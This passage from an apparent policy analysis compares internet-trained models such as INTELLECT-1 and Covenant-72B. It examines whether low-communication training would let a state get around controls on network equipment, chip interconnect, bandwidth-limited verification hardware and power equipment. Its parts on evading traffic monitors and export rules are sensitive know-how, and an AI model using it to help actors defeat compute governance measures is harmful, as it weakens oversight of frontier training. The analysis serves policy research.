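MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored only a little higher than that. Llama 2 7B, which was trained with 1.4 times as much compute, scored 9 points higher than INTELLECT-1.

Nous Research trained Consilience with its own DeMo method, again admitting only approved participants. The version in the table, from the project's first run, did no better than guessing. It used nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks. A run can therefore finish over the internet and still produce a poor model, though this comparison can't show whether the optimiser, the data or something else was responsible.

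The amount of compute Consilience used is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the largest internet runs before Covenant-72B goes up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice what the token count in the Covenant-72B paper implies for Consilience. If the higher figure is right, Covenant-72B did not use the most compute, though it would still be by far the best of these models.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI trained its model with SparseLoCo, and participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Anyone could join without approval if they had at least eight B200s, chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which is more hardware than most hobbyists own. Up to 20 participants could contribute to each round. An average of 16.9 did, and at least 70 contributed at some point.

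A run open to strangers needs a way to reject bad work. Covenant AI's software tested updates on small samples of text to see whether they reduced the model's loss. It also checked whether each update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, which makes it harder to copy someone else's work. About 24 participants submitted updates in an average round, and the run left out roughly 30% of them. Some were left out deliberately, as spares who could quickly replace anyone who dropped out.

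Based on the published settings, the run would have taken roughly 80 days if it never stopped. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so 16.9 participants together processed 6.6 million tokens per step. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 165,000 steps, or 5,500 rounds. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

The reported link speeds, at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, are hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. Participants sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 14 bits for each value and its position, so one update for the whole model was about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at 110 megabits a second takes 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 megabits a second takes 10 minutes. With pauses that long, the chips would have been computing at most two thirds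 of the time.

The numbers would fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips. Downloads could then run at 4 gigabits a second and would take 75 seconds. If this is right, Covenant-72B needed connections much faster than a household's, but ordinary for a data centre.

The team also had to adjust the learning rates during training. Fewer people took part than planned, so the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to leave enough time to reach the intended number of tokens. After about 110,000 steps the loss stopped improving much, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

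Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks with slightly less compute, and Llama 2 70B on two with a little over half the compute. This is a good result, but the comparisons don't isolate the effect of distributed training, because the models learned from different data. Covenant-72B finished its training on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics, which may have helped it on exam questions. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is not very demanding. Results for the chat versions were also mixed. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Covenant-72B's scored 26% and K2's scored 19%, but on simpler word problems, Covenant-72B's scored 64% and K2's scored 79%.

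The 94.5% figure accounts only for time lost to communication. There was no matching run at a single site, so we don't know how much compute was wasted by training the replicas separately.

### Consumer graphics cards

Pluralis has done the most with small machines, by splitting the model across them. In 2025 it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines, combining SWARM's pipeline with compressed activations, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026).

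The next run, Pluralis-8B, took 40 days in May and June 2026. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. About 60 were connected at a time, and nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Pluralis supplied another 44 nodes, including all that held the first and last parts of the model, so the run depended heavily on the company's own machines.

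The Pluralis-8B network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in a data centre. The loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run, which is better evidence about quality than there is for Covenant-72B. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training also worked when some nodes were ten times as fast as others, which is encouraging for a haven with a mixture of old and new chips. But Pluralis-8B used only half the compute of INTELLECT-1, so it is weak evidence about very large runs.

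### Google DeepMind's run across four regions

The closest precedent for a state is a single company's training run across its own data centres. Douillard reports that Google DeepMind used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The sites exchanged data at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which he says existing internet connections between data centres can support. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation.

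The announcement doesn't give the number of tokens or chips, so nobody outside the company can work out the run's compute. It also doesn't give a quality score for this model. Two of its three charts come from simulations. The third, on quality, comes from real training and shows an average benchmark score of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for the ordinary method.

The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describes other experiments, the largest of which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The team also trained two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Such models need to spread work evenly among their parts, and in Decoupled DiLoCo each learner can balance only its own share. The two models still did about as well as with ordinary training,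 but they were small, using 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token.

### A larger model on a simulated network

DiLoCoX-107B has the most parameters, but it hasn't had a comparable training run. After Covenant-72B attracted attention in March 2026, 0G Labs (2026), a cryptocurrency company, claimed in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model eight months earlier over ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connections.

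That description overstates how complete the work was. DiLoCoX artificially limited the speed of its link and trained for 4,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for Pluralis-8B and, by the estimate above, roughly 165,000 for Covenant-72B. A short test on a throttled link can show that the software runs and that the loss falls at first, but not how good the finished model would be. It also doesn't reproduce the changing speeds and dropped connections of a real network.

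According to the press release, communication was also 357 times more efficient than with standard methods, but the comparison is with ordinary all-reduce, which nobody would sensibly use over such a link. 0G Labs said it had begun retraining the model in public and would release the weights and benchmarks. A finished model would be much stronger evidence.

Developers can train even larger models across sites if they don't rely on DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges. NVIDIA, for example, has trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart.

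### The gap to the frontier

The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Dividing this by Covenant-72B's compute gives

5 × 10²⁶ / 4.8 × 10²³ ≈ 1,000

There are no public estimates for the closed models of 2026, so the real gap is probably wider. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. If that continued after Grok 4, frontier compute had about tripled by the time Covenant-72B appeared, and the gap was closer to 3,000-fold.

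Epoch AI also compared computing speeds, and this comparison probably flatters the internet networks. In December 2025 it put the useful speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times less than that of the largest data centres. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The paper's own figures imply a much lower speed. Each participant processed about 393,000 tokens every 40 seconds, so 20 of them together managed

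20 × 6 × 72 billion × 393,000 / 40 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

On this figure the network was about 3,500 times slower than a frontier data centre.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. If they kept growing at that rate and frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between them would shrink by a factor of four each year. A thousandfold gap would then take about five years to close, though Epoch AI estimates five and a half.

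The latest results don't fit this trend very well. Between INTELLECT-1's technical report in December 2024 and Covenant-72B's in March 2026, the compute used to train the leading internet-trained model grew eightfold, or a little over fivefold a year. Compute for frontier models grows about that fast, so internet training was no longer catching up. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but growth from such a small base was always likely to slow down.

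### What further growth would need

Bandwidth probably isn't the main obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that if INTELLECT-1 had used 4-bit numbers and sent only a quarter of each update, it could have trained a model eight times as large over the same links. If the number of tokens grew in proportion to the model's size, training would take 64 times as much compute.

Hiding communication behind training would allow a further increase. A larger model takes longer to synchronise, but its developer would also use more chips, which shortens the time between exchanges. Epoch AI assumes that if the model grows by a factor of *n*, synchronisation takes *n* times as long and the training between exchanges takes 1/*n*^0.7 as long. INTELLECT-1's 7 minutes of communication would still fit behind its 38 minutes of training as long as

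7 × *n* ≤ 38 / *n*^0.7

This gives a model up to 2.7 times as large. Epoch AI rounds this down to two, which means four times the compute.

Covenant-72B confirms part of this prediction. It had 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and spent much less time communicating. But it used only eight times as much compute, because it was trained on about the same amount of text. That came to 15 tokens per parameter, below the Chinchilla ratio of 20. Together with the lower-than-expected participation, this suggests that a shortage of chips limited the project before bandwidth did.

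To keep up 20-fold growth, volunteer networks would have to attract far more hardware. Epoch AI estimated how much they might attract by looking at two earlier projects. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at its peak. At that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute behind GPT-4. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

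Epoch AI concludes from these cases that longer runs on larger networks could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than those of 2025. It thinks this leaves room for 3 to 6 years of growth at the current rate. But if compute grows 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. By this arithmetic, the networks would reach that limit well before the five years they need to catch up, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

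Bitcoin is also a generous comparison, because its miners earn money directly from their machines. Owners of AI chips can usually rent them out, so a training network has to offer them something better than renting. Covenant AI rewards its participants through a blockchain. Pluralis wants contributors to own the model collectively, and splits the weights so that no participant has all of them.

### What this means for a state

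A haven's government wouldn't have to recruit volunteers, so the growth of volunteer networks is a poor guide to what it could do. Covenant-72B ran on about 160 B200 chips. Each does a little over twice as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so together they equal roughly 350 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres have the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, over 800 times as many. That is close to the thousandfold gap in compute, so the number of chips could explain most of the gap, and the gap isn't evidence that slow links limit training runs to about the size of Covenant-72B.

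Suppose a state had 100,000 B200s divided among ten sites, and they worked as efficiently as Covenant-72B's. Each would perform about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second and spend 94.5% of its time computing. In 100 days they would complete

100,000 × 5.3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.945 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is nearly as much as the estimate for Grok 4. It counts operations performed, and the quality-adjusted figure would be lower.

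Some things would be easier for the state than for Covenant AI. It wouldn't need to test updates from its own sites or keep spare participants. It would have ten replicas, fewer than Covenant-72B usually had. With good links, it could also compress updates less.

The published runs don't show that such a large site would work as a DiLoCo node, though. Each site in this example has 10,000 chips, while most of Covenant-72B's participants had eight. Nodes that large would need faster links or larger batches. The run would also perform about 900 times as many operations as Covenant-72B, whose settings needed correcting partway through. A state could make such corrections too, but losing two weeks to a mistake would tie up 100,000 chips instead of 160.

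Google DeepMind may already know how well low-communication training works with large nodes. It has the chips, sites and software, and its four-region run used the kind of network links a state could easily provide. But outsiders don't know how many chips or tokens that run used, so they can't tell whether it was a small demonstration or serious preparation for frontier training.

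## What happens to control over network equipment

A haven that trained one model at ten sites would still need very fast links inside each rack and a reasonable network at each site, but it could connect the sites with ordinary leased lines. Refusing to sell it network equipment would therefore make training less efficient without stopping it. A stronger option is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, using hardware or software at the data centre or in the chips. This could work where inspectors have access, but for a haven, the limits would have to be in the chips before it bought them.

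### Which links are still necessary

Low-communication training affects each layer of the network differently.

| Layer | Use in ordinary training | Need in low-communication training | Effect of denying it to a haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside a server or rack | Tensor parallelism, with many exchanges per step | Unchanged | Severe, but the links come with the chips |
| Switched network between racks | Joins all the chips at a site | Only has to join the chips of one replica | More compute needed, because replicas become smaller and more numerous |
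| High-capacity links between sites | Full gradients at every step | Ordinary leased lines are enough | Small |
| Public internet | Too slow | Enough for small nodes | Hard to deny at all |

Low-communication methods still depend on the fast links inside a node, so these look like the best links to withhold. However, a haven that already has NVIDIA racks also has the links, because NVIDIA builds them into its chips and sells the racks with the switches included. For future sales, Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could cover networking equipment inside nodes and the speed of a chip's memory. But NVIDIA has competitors, and Rahman's list of commercial systems includes Huawei's CloudMatrix, which joins 384 chips and has 49 terabytes of memory, about 3.5 times as much as a 72-chip NVIDIA Blackwell rack.

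A haven can use less network equipment between racks if it uses more compute. A Blackwell rack has 13.8 terabytes of HBM. At ten bytes per parameter, that could hold a model of up to 1.4 trillion parameters, twice the size of DeepSeek-V3, but a model that large would leave no room for intermediate results. A haven without fast switches between racks could therefore keep a separate replica of the model on each rack.

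Dividing the 100,000 chips in the earlier ten-site example into racks of 72 would make nearly 1,400 replicas instead of ten. By Epoch AI's naive extrapolation, the haven would then need 2.6 times as much compute. Standard DiLoCo would probably need much more than that, though a better optimiser might reduce the penalty.

Even mediocre switches would spare the haven most of this cost. Suppose the racks at each site average their gradients at every step, in the ordinary way, so that the site still works as one replica. Around a ring, each rack sends almost two gradients' worth of data per step, or 32 bits per parameter if each number has 16 bits. The step itself takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations. When we divide the data by the time, the number of parameters cancels out:

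bandwidth per rack = 32 × rack's speed / (6 × tokens per rack)

At Covenant-72B's efficiency, a rack of 72 B200s performs about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. If the whole run uses batches of 63 million tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 did, each rack processes about 45,000 tokens per step and needs 4.5 terabits a second of bandwidth. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra racks have 57.6 terabits a second. The haven could therefore manage with less than a tenth of the usual bandwidth if the model fits in a rack and the chips can send gradients while they compute. Mixture-of-experts models would need more, because they do less arithmetic for each weight.

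The links between sites change the most. Those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which at the Chinchilla ratio suits a model with about 1.9 trillion parameters. Each site would process its tenth of the batch in about 14 seconds. If the sites exchanged full 16-bit gradients after every batch, each would have to send 2.2 terabits a second, enough to fill more than 20 lines of 100 gigabits a second. DiLoCo with *H* = 30 would cut the average to 75 gigabits a second, and sending 4-bit numbers would cut it further to 19 gigabits. One 100-gigabit line per site would then be enough, even if averaging around a ring doubled the traffic.

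So a ban on only the newest switches and optical equipment would achieve little. A complete ban imposed before the haven built its sites could force it towards one replica per rack. By the estimate above, that would be like losing more than half of its chips. Such a ban would be useful, but the haven could make up for the loss with more chips or more time.

A complete ban would also need many countries to take part. A design guide from AMD for clusters of 1,024 to 8,192 chips names switches from Arista, Ciena, Cisco, Dell, Juniper and Nokia. All except Nokia, which is Finnish, began as American companies, so the United States could cut off much of the supply. But Huawei makes data-centre switches too, and a haven that needs only a tenth of the usual bandwidth could use older or second-hand equipment.

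### US export rules on interconnect

The United States has already tried to limit the links between chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached thresholds for both arithmetic performance and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions together.

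The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either one. NVIDIA released the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second but almost the same arithmetic speed for AI work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and had to design the training around the slower links, but V3 was still one of the best models of its time.

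The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the limit a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria for chips with simpler ones, which, according to a BIS summary, no longer include interconnect bandwidth. The rule now restricts a chip if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its area. BIS cited public comments, recent technological developments and a review of how the earlier rule had affected national security. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the changes as an attempt to counter workarounds.

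Removing the limit made the controls stricter, since a powerful chip now needed a licence however slow its links were. BIS published the rule about a month before the DiLoCo paper came out, so the change wasn't a response to DiLoCo. The 2022 limit had applied to the fast links inside a node, which low-communication training still needs. It failed because it was set too high. A chip with links running at 400 gigabytes a second could still train large models, so NVIDIA could comply and still sell chips that were useful for the purpose BIS was worried about.

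BIS can also control switches and cables based on how the buyer intends to use them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its goods will help to develop, produce, operate, install or maintain a supercomputer in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Before the 2023 revision, a company argued that storage and networking devices might be present in a facility without being "used" for a restricted purpose. BIS replied that it takes an "expansive view" of the goods involved in development and production. It agreed to exempt equipment that plays no part in the listed activities, such as a manufacturer's office network, but said the exporter has to check that the equipment qualifies.

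This gives the United States a legal basis for refusing to supply a haven's training sites, if the haven is on the list. But enforcement depends on what the exporter knows. Another commenter pointed out that a buyer could install an ordinary computer and quietly expand it into a supercomputer later. BIS answered that exporters must act on information they come across in the normal course of business, but that it doesn't expect them to collect a statement from every computer user in China. An ordinary switch has many innocent uses, so an exporter could easily sell one to a haven without suspecting anything.

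A further rule (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had, by default, refused licences to export advanced chips to China, but it now considers some applications case by case. To qualify, a chip must stay below a limit on processing performance and have a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

There is still no limit on interconnect bandwidth. The exporter has to declare the chip's figure, which BIS defines as the total rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. An independent American laboratory must confirm that the true figure is no higher than the declared one, but any declared figure is acceptable. The H200 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, one and a half times the 2022 limit, without being disqualified.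 The declarations would give BIS good data if it wanted to bring the limit back.

### How slower links raise the cost

Outsiders who can't keep fast network equipment out of a haven might still hope to slow the connections between its nodes. Rahman's simulator gives a rough idea of how slow those connections would have to be. The table shows the cheapest hardware that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP of local-equivalent compute with small nodes at each connection speed.

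| Bandwidth | Hardware cost | Compared with 1 gigabit a second | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | $12.9 million | 1 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 300 megabits a second | $18.6 million | 1.4 times | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 megabits a second | $30.7 million | 2.4 times | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 megabits a second | $118.6 million | 9 times | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 megabits a second | $2.79 billion | 216 times | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

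Cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits a second only slightly more than doubles the cost. Rahman estimates that training at 100 megabits costs about three times as much as at a single well-connected site, which a determined developer could afford. Costs climb steeply below that, and cutting the bandwidth from 30 to 10 megabits multiplies them by almost 24.

The rise is slow at first because a developer can adapt by synchronising less often, choosing a different size of model and adding chips to make up for the lost efficiency. These measures work tolerably well down to 30 megabits a second, but at 10 megabits they are apparently no longer enough. The efficiency figures imply that the 10-megabit run performs only about a third as many operations as the 30-megabit run, despite having far more hardware, so most of its chips must be idle waiting for data.

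The slowest run produces a better model, and dividing each run's cost by its quality-adjusted compute makes the slowest run 130 times as expensive as the fastest, instead of 216. Either way, a cap would have to be well below 100 megabits a second to make much difference. According to measurements that Rahman cites, the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits a second and uploads at 57, while the Chinese averages are 207 and 47. Training would cost $30.7 million at the American speeds and $34.3 million at the Chinese ones.

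Rahman rejects caps on internet connections as a countermeasure. A useful cap would have to slow everyone's connection far below its current speed, which would be politically unacceptable. If the cap applied only to suspicious customers, officials would have too many broadband accounts to check. And a developer that has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the chips in each node will readily pay for a better connection. Rahman says caps would be highly effective against companies and other private groups if a government did impose them, but would have little effect on states.

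The table is also based on nodes with no more computing power than 16 H100s. A haven's larger sites would need faster lines, since they finish each step sooner or train larger models. The ten-site example needs 19 gigabits a second per site, almost 200 times the 100 megabits in the middle of the table, so a cap that barely slowed a network of small nodes could severely slow this one. Other countries could cut or slow the cables that cross the haven's borders, but training traffic between its own cities wouldn't use them. To limit that traffic, they would have to deny the haven telecommunications equipment in general, and it would still have whatever fibre and equipment it had already installed.

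### Limits built into chips or clusters

Limits could instead apply to the chips themselves. In a 2024 report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, Kulp and colleagues proposed a mechanism called Fixed Set, which would let a small group of chips exchange data freely with each other but make it hard to network them with any others. The owner could still use each group to run AI models for customers, but would struggle to combine many groups into one training run.

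Rahman writes that Fixed Set would directly block the communication between nodes that DiLoCo needs, but that depends on how much data a group could still send outside. DiLoCo is designed for slow links, so blocking only high-speed connections would leave it largely unaffected. A group that serves customers has to send and receive some data, so the limit must be high enough for that traffic but too low for training.

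*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more communication a model needs for training than for answering questions. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the same size as DeepSeek-V3. A replica that took a training step every 10 seconds would exchange about 260 gigabytes a second with the other replicas, counting both directions. A 72-chip node that only answered questions would send about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. Training therefore needs nearly 190,000 times as much communication, so there seems to be a wide range of limits that would restrict training but still let the node answer questions.

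They then built a small working version, under a supervisor from MIRI's technical governance team. It had two nodes with two A100 chips each, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. A program on each node counted the data passing through and sent the totals to a central database, which raised an alarm if traffic was too high.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two nodes. The nodes exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a small mixture-of-experts model. When the nodes answered text queries, traffic averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images produced bursts of up to 700 kilobytes a second, and generating video produced less traffic because each video takes so much computing. Based on these results, they chose an alarm threshold of 1 megabyte a second. A second alarm would go off if the total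 exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour.

One experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo and *H* = 500 to test whether low-communication training could escape detection. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The training was still easy to detect, because the nodes exchanged 150 to 200 megabytes a second whenever they synchronised, at least 150 times the alarm threshold of 1 megabyte a second. If that threshold had been an enforced cap instead, sending the model's 16-gigabyte update would have taken more than four hours.

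This result is useful, but it covers only the simplest version of DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't compress the updates or send them in fragments. With Covenant-72B's settings (*H* = 30 and 146-fold compression), the DeepSeek-R1 example would need about 60 megabytes a second. That is only about 40 times the traffic of a node that answers questions, down from nearly 190,000 times. A limit could still separate the two, but the margin would be even smaller for a smaller model with longer steps. The limit itself might also have to rise, because the 72-chip node in their own estimate would already exceed it at 1.4 megabytes a second.

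Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several weaknesses in the prototype. The monitoring software runs on the owner's computers, so the owner could easily falsify the readings. It took a reading only every 15 seconds and watched only some of the possible connections. Four chips do not represent a real data centre well, and the links inside each node were about 20 times slower than those in a good node. Large companies may also run models in ways that need more communication than these tests did. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, though an inspector could allow for this by sending the weights through a trusted server.

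They consider the mechanism promising and are fairly confident in their conclusions, but less confident in the details. They don't know whether someone could complete a dangerous training run with much less traffic than basic DiLoCo needs.

Reinforcement learning is probably a bigger problem for limits on communication than better compression is. Generating attempts at tasks is the same activity as answering customers' questions and produces similar traffic, so a limit can't restrict one without restricting the other. It might catch the transfer of new weights after each update, but developers can make those transfers very small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that reinforcement learning may get around the limits and leave the question for later work.

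A limit on outside traffic also cannot prevent training within a single group of chips. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, one 72-chip rack could perform 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, about two thirds of what Covenant-72B used. An agreement meant to prevent training at that scale would have to keep the groups small. But smaller groups would be less convenient for running large models, so the chips' owners would resist.

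### Why caps could work inside a data centre but not on the internet

Rahman rejects bandwidth caps while Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend them, but they are considering different settings. Rahman finds that regulators can't ignore small groups of chips that have only ordinary internet connections, because those connections are fast enough for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ask whether a data centre that inspectors already know about can safely be allowed to run models if its internal network is restricted far more than usual.

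Sarbakysh and Moskvin also roughly agree with Rahman on the speed at which training becomes impractical. They suggest a limit of 1 to 10 megabits a second between nodes, and costs in Rahman's simulator rise steeply as the speed falls from 30 to 10. The simulator assumes heavy compression, so its result is better evidence for a strict limit than the test with uncompressed DiLoCo. Holding a whole country's internet connections to 10 megabits a second would be absurd, but the same limit might cause little trouble inside a data centre that only runs models, since text takes up so little bandwidth.

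Limits on data centres work only if the owner cooperates or an inspector can check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which countries would install purpose-built verification hardware in each other's data centres, and estimates that it could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Another group has already built a prototype that limits bandwidth with programmable network cards, which would be harder to tamper with than ordinary software. A haven would refuse to install either. A haven that had once belonged to the agreement might already have such devices, but it could remove them after expelling the inspectors. The devices would then give other countries a clear warning and some time to respond, but not lasting control.

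Chip-exporting countries could impose limits without the haven's consent by having them built into chips at the factory. The United States has the most influence because its companies design most of the leading chips. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends encouraging manufacturers to develop built-in security features by promising to exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, which would require security mechanisms in advanced chips before export, such as periodic checks on a chip's location. Lawmakers could require a limit on communication in the same way.

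The engineering is at an early stage. Ansari (2026) complains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that policy proposals rely on hardware mechanisms that hardly anyone has examined as an engineer would. A haven would own the chips and could spend years trying to defeat the limits in private. MIRI warns that the security in current chips isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the chips' secret keys. Fixed Set would need much stronger protection.

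It would also not affect chips the haven already had. Rahman notes that no current chip includes Fixed Set, and that manufacturers can't add it later unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Older chips would stay unrestricted for as long as they worked, and low-communication methods can combine them with newer ones. New chips would also be unrestricted if they came from a country that didn't require the feature.

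## What happens to control over power for a single campus

A haven that already has chips still has to power them, and few places on any grid can supply a very large training site. Outsiders could make powering such a site harder by refusing to sell the haven large transformers and turbines. Splitting the run among several sites weakens this control considerably, because each site needs a smaller grid connection and less specialized equipment. The haven still needs at least as much electricity in total, so limits on its fuel or power stations would be about as effective as before.

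### Why a large site is hard to power

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts usually has to connect to the high-voltage transmission grid, and the utility may have to build lines and substations first. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, US grid operators take over 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more. Transmission lines also limit how much power a site can draw. The highest-capacity corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, though some direct-current lines in China, India and the EU carry over 10.

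Large transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use, also cause delays. The International Energy Agency surveyed industry leaders for *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* and found that buying one takes up to four years, twice as long as in 2021. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, cites a mid-2025 survey that put the average lower, at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.

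A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power, usually from gas, but large turbines are even harder to get. An expert at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, puts the wait for them at more than five years in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) reports waits of up to eight years. Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) and GE Vernova (United States) have taken 90% of orders for heavy-duty gas turbines over the last decade, so an embargo on large turbines would need only a few governments to agree.

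Such an embargo would work slowly, though. A heavy-duty turbine ordered from GE Vernova in 2026 won't arrive until 2031, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekanın enerji yarışı türbine takıldı*, so refusing the order wouldn't affect training before then. Withholding spare parts might work sooner, since turbines need regular overhauls and few suppliers can make the blades. But it would also threaten the whole population's electricity supply in the haven, which many governments would hesitate to do.

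An embargo on transformers would be harder to organise. The United States itself relies on imports, which the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated would make up 80% of its power transformer supply in 2025. Power Peak Digest reports that a Chinese manufacturer has delivered very large transmission units to the United States within a year, while some Western factories quote three to six years. This is only one trade report, but if it is even roughly right, an embargo without China would achieve little.

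### What a smaller site can buy

A site of one or two megawatts can use pad-mounted transformers, the metal cabinets that stand outside shopping centres and factories. Manufacturers build them in standard sizes for many kinds of customer, and diesel generators of a megawatt or two are just as common, although buyers may still have to wait for either. Power Magazine quotes a Wood Mackenzie forecast that the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers will probably get worse, because data centres, factories and vehicle chargers all need them.

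Sites of tens of megawatts fall in between. The EPRI expert gives a wait of 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines, about half the wait for large ones, but demand for the smaller ones is growing. In Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, two EPRI experts say that data centres compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 megawatts, though not usually for the largest ones.

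Turbines are also sold second-hand. cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI* describes the sale of two used 14.5-megawatt turbines for $12.5 million. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive, much longer than EPRI estimates for small turbines. The data centre company Crusoe has ordered 13 turbines based on aircraft engines, with a combined output of 650 megawatts.

An equipment supplier quoted in the same article says some developers put more than 100 small turbines at a single site. So a haven that can't get large turbines could still build a large campus with small ones, by accepting a higher cost and probably lower reliability.

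### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI asked how a company might train a model with 10 gigawatts if no single place could supply that much power. It found 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, mostly because they run only when demand peaks. Its design puts a data centre near each station and connects the centres in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Epoch AI doubts that these stations would be available, but thinks companies could find as much power in the same areas.

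The sites average full gradients after every batch, as a single data centre would, rather than using DiLoCo. Distributing the training therefore shouldn't affect the quality of the model, but the sites have to average the gradients very quickly, which is difficult.

The imaginary model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, since larger ones would bring sharply diminishing returns. The time for each update follows from these numbers:

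2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days / 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds

Epoch AI allows synchronisation to add at most 5% to this, or about 250 milliseconds. At 16 bits per number, the gradient comes to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). With links of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, the exchange takes

1.15 / 6 ≈ 0.19 seconds

plus 24 milliseconds for light to travel round the ring. The total is about 220 milliseconds, just inside the limit. A 100-day run would therefore last at most five days longer than at a single site. In practice the delay could be shorter, because sites can start sending gradients for the last layers while they are still computing the rest.

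Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Each link would need about 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits a second, or about 120 pairs of fibres at 64 channels per pair. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centres, and the chips would cost another $150 billion or so.

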